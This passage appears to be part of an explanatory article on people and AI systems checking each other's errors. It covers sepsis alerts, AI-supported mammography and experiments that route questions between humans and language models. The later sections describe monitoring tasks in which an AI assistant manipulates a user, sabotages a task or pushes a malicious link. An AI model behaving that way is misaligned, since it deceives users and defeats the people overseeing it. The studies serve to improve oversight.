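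If one of the checkers is a person, the information that passes between person and machine can also cause failures. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for these while a system is still on the drawing board:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes.
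2. Mark every point where one passes information to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failure modes at each point, such as output that is inaccurate, unstable or hard to understand.
4. Work out what each failure mode would look like in this particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, small changes in the data make the recommended sequence keep changing. A controller who can't understand the changes in time may start to ignore the system, even when it is right, or may accept its advice without understanding it. Testing only the AI's accuracy would reveal neither problem. Possible remedies include a warning when conditions near the edge of the operating envelope, and monitoring for controllers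 who accept or reject an unusual share of recommendations.

Larwood and colleagues did not test the method on a real system, so there is no evidence yet of how many failures it would catch. It does direct attention to the kind of exchange that failed in Austin, where a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove on because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. An analyst who had marked that exchange on a diagram would have had to ask what the car should do if the answer was wrong.

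## Hospitals: a sepsis alert and AI in breast-cancer screening

Hospitals also use software to catch illness that doctors and nurses miss. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, is an obvious target. About one in three people who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software serves more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gives fixed weights to items in a patient's record, such as vital signs, lab results and drug orders, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The score updates about every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when it passes a threshold the hospital chooses. The model drew on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's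 *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

### The test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. They applied it to 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, with the alert set at a score of 6. They excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

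| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it flagged 18 per cent of all stays. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it caught. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have speeded up.

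The researchers also calculated the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

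In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that each hospital has to choose a balance when setting the alert threshold, because a lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. That is a fair point about the number of missed cases, but it can't explain the gap in AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

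### A model that followed the doctors

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis rather than to a mistake in its analysis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and their orders are among the best predictors of that. The original model included antibiotics among its inputs.

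*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) gives the results of a later Michigan study that used the scores of 77,000 adult patients to test how much this mattered.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

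This looks like shortcut learning, much as an image classifier may recognise a boat by the water around it. An order for a blood culture is a good sign of sepsis, but it is useless as a warning to the doctor who placed it. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because sepsis is harder for anyone to spot before it has developed. Even so, the model was almost no help when doctors most needed a warning.

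Relying on doctors' orders also makes the model a poor backup. If doctors don't suspect sepsis, they order no cultures or antibiotics, so the record lacks the entries that would raise the score. The model is therefore most likely to fail when the doctors have failed too. This is the same positive covariance that makes separately written programs fail together.

### When the patients change

The share of flagged patients who have sepsis can differ between two hospitals even if the alert separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both. Suppose it catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. If 7 per cent of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, about 31 per cent of the flagged patients will have it. If only 2 per cent do, the figure drops to about 11 per cent. Patriot missile crews had the same problem in 2003, when nearly all the aircraft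 in the sky were friendly.

The usefulness of each clinical measurement for detecting sepsis also varies between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95 per cent of the measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis, but in intensive care only 38 per cent did. Much of the difference is probably because most intensive-care patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, although a department with fewer patients will also produce fewer significant results. Only lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, had a consistent link in all nine departments. Machine-learning models handled these differences better than scores based on fixed rules.

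Models also go out of date as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Of every 100 later patients, 11 had sepsis. The model missed about one more of those 11 than it would have at its 2008–2010 error rates, and raised about seven more false alarms among the other 89.

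COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, even though there were 35 per cent fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

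The researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were right. Many of the patients were gravely ill, and some may have met the criteria for sepsis. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with a viral infection. The nurses had noticed the change on their own, which suggests that staff who receive alerts can also act as a check on the model.

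### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of weights, and each hospital can retrain it on data from its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

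Researchers tested the revised sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first. At each health system, they set the alert to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggered an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
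| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model did better than the original at every site, and it seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

The model's performance varies enough between sites to matter to a hospital deciding whether to use it. An alert set at Emory's score of 37 would catch far fewer cases at Michigan, where the threshold had to be 14. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The model did worst at the two specialist centres, where patients are more complicated to treat and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

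The last row of the table shows another limit. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. Patients who arrive already very ill are therefore outside the model's operating envelope until the laboratory reports their count. At Michigan, this applied to nearly a third of sepsis cases.

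The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions they used. Easy cases also raised the overall figures. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

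Staff see repeated alerts during a stay, and the model looks worse when it is assessed on those instead of on one score for the whole stay. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays in a Boston hospital network. AUROC was 0.86 when they used the peak score for each stay, but 0.62 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the alerts for eight hours after each one cut AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later warning that mattered. The team used the version without local training, which probably explains part of the gap between their hourly figure and the higher ones from the retrained copies.

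None of these evaluations tested whether the revised model saves lives. The strongest evidence for sepsis alerts in general comes from *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled 18 studies of various systems. Patients were about 19 per cent less likely to die where an alert was in use. An alert with many false alarms may still help if it makes staff look again at a patient. But a hospital that installs an alert may also improve its sepsis treatment in other ways, so the alert may not explain the whole difference in deaths.

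Another problem is that Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient whom both the doctors and the model missed was counted as not having sepsis, so the results leave out the shared failures that matter most. Breast-cancer screening allows a better test, because many of the cancers that everyone missed are diagnosed later.

### Marks on mammograms

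A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, on which a tumour may appear as a faint shadow or a few bright specks. The older kind of software, *computer-aided detection* (CAD), marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to examine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi found that these marks, or prompts, helped some readers on some cases and harmed others, even though the radiologist still looks at the whole picture and can ignore a false mark.

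A prompt can draw a reader's eye to a cancer she had overlooked. But if she has come to rely on prompts, she may search an unmarked area less carefully, or drop a suspicion because the software marked nothing there. The benefit then falls on the cancers that the software detects and the harm on those it misses. An illustrative set of 100 cancers shows how the two can cancel out:

| | Found by the reader alone | Found with prompts |
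|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers that the software marks | 64 | 68 |
| 20 cancers that it misses | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 74 | 74 |

If a study compared only the totals, the software would appear to make no difference, even though four women were better off and four were worse off. The balance also depends on the reader's skill. Weaker readers have more to gain from the prompts. A reader who already finds nearly all the cancers the software marks has little to gain, and can still miss unmarked ones they would otherwise have found.

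### The MASAI trial

Newer programs give each mammogram a risk score as well as marking suspicious areas. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Standard Swedish screening uses two for every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see the program's marks.

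Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, reports that all four screening sites were in south-west Sweden. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening was due. These include cancers that the radiologists and the software both missed, and some that grew after the scan.

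Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes. The number of cancers found at screening follows from the sensitivity and the number of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
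|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they did 44 per cent less reading. Standard screening takes two readings per woman, or 200 for every 100 women, and a 44 per cent cut leaves 112. Roughly 88 scans in 100 must therefore have gone to one radiologist and 12 to two.

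The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, and decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI support narrowly passed the test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the outcome as fewer missed cancers, which is true of the counts, but chance alone could have produced the difference.

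The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75, against 89 in the other group), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These comparisons were only descriptive and rest on small numbers.

Screening with AI support found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between the two, because it rises with every extra cancer found, whether dangerous or not. According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. These may well be early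 diagnoses, but only longer follow-up can show whether finding them earlier saves lives.

The German PRAIM study also found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI support and did not recall more women for further tests. It took place in ordinary screening practice, so it is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond Swedish trial sites. But PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI system. If they used it more often for certain kinds of scan, or if the keenest users were also the best readers, the two groups would have differed even without AI. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. MASAI was randomised, so it is stronger evidence that AI support caused the improvement.

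### When the AI is wrong

These results are averages over scans on which the AI was mostly right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

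| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right about four times in five when the suggestion was right, but less than half the time when it was wrong. This is automation bias, and it erased most of the inexperienced readers' skill on the scans with wrong suggestions. The gap between the two figures includes some help from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones.

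The review warns against applying the percentages to practice. The researchers used no real AI system and planted wrong suggestions on 30 per cent of the later scans. If wrong suggestions lower an inexperienced reader's accuracy by 60 percentage points on the affected scans, errors on 30 per cent of scans lower her overall accuracy by 18 points, and errors on 3 per cent lower it by 1.8. Choosing the exact BI-RADS category is also a finer judgement than deciding whether to recall a woman. However, automation complacency may make rare errors harder to catch.

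A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar effect when nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, the last result is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't affect experts, and the mammogram experiment suggests they do.

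*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a person and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. It also mentions that readers may reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

### How the screening workflow limits the risk

MASAI's results are compatible with these experiments, because the trial measured how women fared under the whole arrangement, including the effects of any automation bias among its radiologists. If some radiologists followed wrong suggestions, the harm was smaller than the benefit of the right ones.

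Several features of the workflow probably kept it small. The AI only set how many radiologists read each scan, so it never cleared a woman by itself. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, lead author Jessie Gommers thinks at least one radiologist must still read each scan. The highest-risk scans got two readers, so the scans most likely to show cancer received the most human attention. False alarms were also easier to correct than in a Patriot van or a moving car. A woman recalled by mistake has an anxious wait, but she gets further tests before any treatment, and those tests give clinicians new information.

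The trial's rule is weakest when a cancer gets a low score. Two radiologists would read the scan under standard screening, but only one does under the trial's rule, and the low score may make that radiologist less suspicious. If the same tumours are hard for both the AI and the radiologist to detect, both will miss them. The interval cancers show that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the gains in this trial, but not how often it happened, because the published totals combine women whose scans had one reader with those whose scans had two.

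Screening also gives the software a more consistent task than a hospital ward does, because technicians take the same standard views of mostly healthy women. The first sepsis model used doctors' orders, which reflected what the doctors already suspected. A program that reads a screening image before any radiologist has seen it cannot be influenced by the radiologist's suspicions, so it provides a more independent check.

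### What the trial could not test

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that getting started is fairly easy because a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Many Swedish regions have begun to do so. Epic's sepsis model was also easy to switch on, but its accuracy varied from one hospital to another.

MASAI tested one arrangement at four sites in one part of Sweden. A new scanner may produce images with different contrast or noise, and a change that looks trivial to a radiologist can shift an AI system's scores. If scores fall, more cancers will go to a single reader. Women screened elsewhere may also differ in age, breast density or how often they attend. American women often have a mammogram every year, and usually only one radiologist reads it, so software there could not save a second reading and would have to be shown to work as an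 extra check.

A clinic can detect some of these changes quickly by watching how many scans the AI sends to two readers and how many women the radiologists recall. Nurses at Michigan noticed a similar jump in sepsis alerts within weeks. A rise in missed cancers is harder to spot. In a clinic that screens 10,000 women, the MASAI rates imply about 15 or 16 interval cancers over two years, so even a rise of a third would add only about five, which could easily be chance.

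Skill loss may take longer still to appear. The radiologists in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without this kind of help, and the screening phase lasted only 20 months. Their successors may train with AI marks on the screen from the start. They will also get less practice, because there will be 44 per cent fewer readings to share, and most of the scans they read alone will have low scores and very few cancers. If Bainbridge's argument about pilots and plant operators applies here, they will get worse at finding what the software misses. The wrong-suggestion experiments add to the concern, because inexperienced readers were the most easily misled.

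None of this evidence shows that radiologists have lost skill through AI-supported screening. Reading fewer scans could also leave them less tired and give them more time for difficult ones. A clinic could check for a loss of skill by having its radiologists read a sample of past scans without AI every year, including some with cancers the software missed. If their accuracy on these scans fell over the years, the clinic would know before its interval cancers began to rise.

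## Experiments on human-AI teams

The MASAI trial never had the AI read scans alone, so it can show that the software improved screening, but not that radiologists and the software together did better than the software would have alone. To demonstrate complementarity, where a team outperforms both the person and the machine, an experiment has to measure each alone and both together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on human-AI teams published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

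| Team compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

A human-AI team can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI managed 73 per cent, and people who used the AI reached 69 per cent. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but using its answers alone would have added another four. Comparing a team only with people working alone may therefore show no more than that the AI is good at the task.

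Teams did worse than the better partner working alone mainly on tasks that involved a decision, such as classifying an image. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. However, the average gain on creative tasks was not clearly above zero, and only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from them. Teams also tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to take advice on it. In a bird-identification experiment, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

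The meta-analysis's search ended three months after GPT-4 came out, so the experiments mostly used older and narrower systems. Shi and colleagues similarly criticize the wider literature, much of which has people and weak models predict things like reoffending or income. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) still describes complementarity as hard to achieve in experiments, but it relies largely on the same meta-analysis and pools no new results.

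### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the model could do well, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more than those without it and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Graders rated their work more than 40 per cent higher.

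The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. It was a business case in which interview notes changed the meaning of the figures in a spreadsheet. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The radiologists who saw wrong suggestions also did worse than they would have done alone.

This experiment measured how much AI helps or harms people, not whether the team beat the AI alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well solve the business case, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do today. They are better evidence that skilled professionals can fail to notice when a task has moved outside a model's operating envelope.

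### People and GPT-5-mini on 952 questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested a newer model on more varied work. It used questions from existing tests of reading, factual knowledge, science and reasoning. It also used transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving a user or sabotaging a task, and asked whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

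GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They recruited 420 people online, collected at least three human answers to each question and took the majority answer. They tuned their routing rules on 40 per cent of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 (41.0%) | 85 (8.9%) | 475 (49.9%) |
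| People wrong | 266 (27.9%) | 211 (22.2%) | 477 (50.1%) |
| Total | 656 (68.9%) | 296 (31.1%) | 952 |

A perfect router would use the human answer on the 85 questions that only people got right, and so would answer 741 of the 952 questions (77.8 per cent) correctly. The best real router scored 69.3 per cent, about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

The ceiling for perfect routing was fairly low because people and the model struggled with many of the same questions. If their errors had been independent, the share of questions that only people got right would have been about 15.5 per cent instead of 8.9 per cent, and perfect routing would have reached about 84 per cent. The table gives a kappa of about 0.26, close to the 0.28 between people and OpenCLIP on altered photographs. Some of the overlap may come from the set-up, because Xu and colleagues let participants consult the internet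 and other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI exclusively. Some of the "human" errors may therefore have come from those tools.

The results varied by task. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the eight sets of questions.

| Task | People | AI | Best router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | 69.4 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.4 |
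| Understanding long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| Spotting manipulation of a user (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 79.7 |

Three of the four extra correct answers came from looking up facts and one from the science questions. The science answer may be partly due to a flaw in the test, which always listed the correct option first. People chose the first option 38 per cent of the time on those questions and 21 per cent on other multiple-choice questions.

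A gain of four answers could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues calculate that, if the true gain were 0.4 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only 5.4 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore too small to establish whether routing helped slightly or not at all, but it shows that these routers missed nearly all of the possible gain.

### Why confidence picked the wrong questions

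Confidence is the obvious basis for deciding whether to use the AI's answer or the human's. The simplest rule kept the AI's answer if the AI's confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise used the human answer. Other versions also required the people to be confident, or compared the two confidence scores. The researchers first adjusted the scores so that, for example, answers given with 70 per cent confidence would be right about 70 per cent of the time.

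Such a rule works only if people can correct the AI's least confident answers, but those answers were to questions that nobody got right.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

A low confidence threshold sends people many questions they can't answer. Raising it sends them more of the 85 useful questions, but also risks replacing more of the AI's correct answers with wrong human ones. The router sent people only nine of the 85. The AI's confidence averaged 0.25 on those nine and 0.70 on the other 76. The net gain was about four answers, so the router must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

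Tuning the threshold better would not have solved the problem, since even a threshold chosen using the test answers reached only 69.5 per cent. Matching confidence to accuracy on average is not enough either. A model that is right on 70 per cent of questions and always reports 70 per cent confidence matches perfectly, but its confidence gives a router no basis for treating one question differently from another.

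On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.5). These tasks made up less than a fifth of the test questions but a third of the 85 that only people got right. When judging possible sabotage, the AI made errors about 40 per cent of the time, and its confidence stayed high. Human judgement could add more on these tasks than on most others, but the router had no usable signal for when to send a question to a person.

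### What people did with the AI's suggestions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways to make people more useful on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, new participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered those on which it had high confidence, and passed the rest to people. It then combined the responses into a final answer. The table gives individual accuracy in per cent on 122 low-confidence questions.

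| | Unassisted | With two suggestions | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5 | 60.9 | 35.8 |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3 | 24.6 | 20.5 |
| All 122 | 28.4 | 38.3 | 26.3 |

The AI's suggestions raised people's scores to match its own, which was 37.7 per cent on these questions. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI already got right, where routing the question to a person gains nothing. People adopted a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. They did well when a suggestion was easy to check, such as one that pointed to a passage in a long story. On tedious questions, they tended to accept the suggestion without doing the work.

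Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but their evidence for it is limited. Only 46 people took part in this version. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy rose slightly, by 5.3 points, although that could be chance. The confidence interval for this gain also overlaps with the one for the gain when the AI was right.

Breaking up the questions helped with some factual searches, where each step was a separate lookup, but it failed on all 17 deception questions in this part of the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

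When the AI assists people, 77.8 per cent is not a firm limit on what the team can do. Xu and colleagues describe the 211 questions that neither side got right as beyond any combination of the two, but this is true only of routing each question to one side or the other. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people and machines that exchange information can reach an answer neither started with. This may have happened on 11 very hard academic questions, where unassisted people and the AI both scored zero. People who saw the AI's two suggestions answered two of the questions correctly, which is too few to rule out luck.

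### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues continued this work with 3,957 items about AI safety and two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They argue in their October 2026 paper that complementarity should be an engineering goal for AI safety, but the paper is mainly experimental, and most of its results are evidence against the methods they tested.

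Routing items between people and Sonnet could improve accuracy more than in the earlier experiment because the two were almost equally accurate, at 62.5 and 65.3 per cent. People alone were right on 12.7 per cent of items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5 per cent. A perfect router can beat the better partner by at most the smaller of these two shares, so the highest possible accuracy was 78.0 per cent.

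People were also better partners for a model than another model was. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. On seven of the eight sets of items, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. This supports the prediction from N-version programming that a less accurate checker can be more useful if its errors differ more from those of the system it checks.

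The routers again achieved little of the possible gain. On 3,163 held-out items, Sonnet scored 67.0 per cent alone. Choosing whichever side gave more consistent answers raised this to 67.9 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for perfect routing. The improvement was statistically significant but did not hold across tasks. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the team averaged 0.3 points below the better partner alone. One rule always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 items that people could have corrected.

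A router can use information other than confidence, such as the patterns the earlier experiment had found in who was right. On the manipulation transcripts, for example, people noticed an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for another language model, which read each question and decided who should answer it. The patterns did not carry over reliably to new tasks. This router did about 5 points better than its AI partner on one test of deception, but about 7 points worse on questions about culture and about 1 point worse on average.

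Assistance did more harm than in the earlier experiment. Raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions became much less likely to correct Sonnet's errors. Raters who worked through smaller questions with Gemini also became much less likely to correct Gemini's errors, with an accuracy of 21.8 per cent on them, compared with 36.2 per cent for unassisted raters. On one set of unsafe plans for a household robot, accuracy was 89.7 per cent without assistance, 81.2 per cent with suggestions and 84.9 per cent with smaller questions.

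The experiment's displays may explain part of this. On the culture questions, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. The assistants could not search the web, but the comparison models could on some tasks. On factual searches, raters who saw suggestions were 26 points less accurate than unassisted raters, possibly because the suggestions were poor. The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters was observational.

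### Whether the missing gain can be recovered

Both teams believe that better methods could recover much of the gain. Their best precedent is a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI complementarity*, in which people scored 80.6 per cent, the AI 87.7 per cent and a combination of the two 89.3 per cent. Raters also relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues propose testing that approach on safety tasks, along with asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. All three studies share a senior researcher, Rishub Jain, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another study from the same group.

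A more pessimistic view is that people will have less to contribute as models improve. The meta-analysis supports this view, since teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. In the 952-question experiment, people were right on 85 of the AI's 296 errors, or 29 per cent. If a better model made errors on only 5 per cent of questions and people could still correct 29 per cent of them, perfect routing would add at most 1.4 percentage points to accuracy. The safety experiment does not refute this view, because Shi and colleagues picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent. They rejected others because models made almost no errors on them. On one of these, a test of finding hidden back doors in code, the screening model scored 95.8 per cent.

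However, average accuracy is a poor measure of how much a correction matters. A model that judges 99 per cent of transcripts correctly but misses the one in which an agent is stealing money still needs checking. The human contribution was also relatively large on the deception tasks, where an error could do the most damage. The participants were not specialists. Experts might correct more of a strong model's errors in their own fields, but neither experiment tested this.

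Ferrario and colleagues question whether complementarity is the right measure. A team achieves it by outscoring each of its members, so a team that scores 36 per cent qualifies if its members score 30 and 35 alone, though nobody should rely on such a team. Measuring it also requires knowing the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about her current patient. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. Complementarity also doesn't measure what the gain costs. Xu and colleagues paid participants £15 an hour, and each answer took about three minutes, so three answers to a question cost about £2.20. If a router had people answer 50 questions to gain four correct answers, each extra correct answer would cost roughly £28. That would be a low price for uncovering sabotage, but too much to spend on a quiz question.

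Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a human-AI process is reliable, alongside its stability after software updates and the competence of the people involved. The experiments are compatible with this view. A hospital or laboratory can use past results to decide whether to adopt such a process, even though those results can't settle an individual case.

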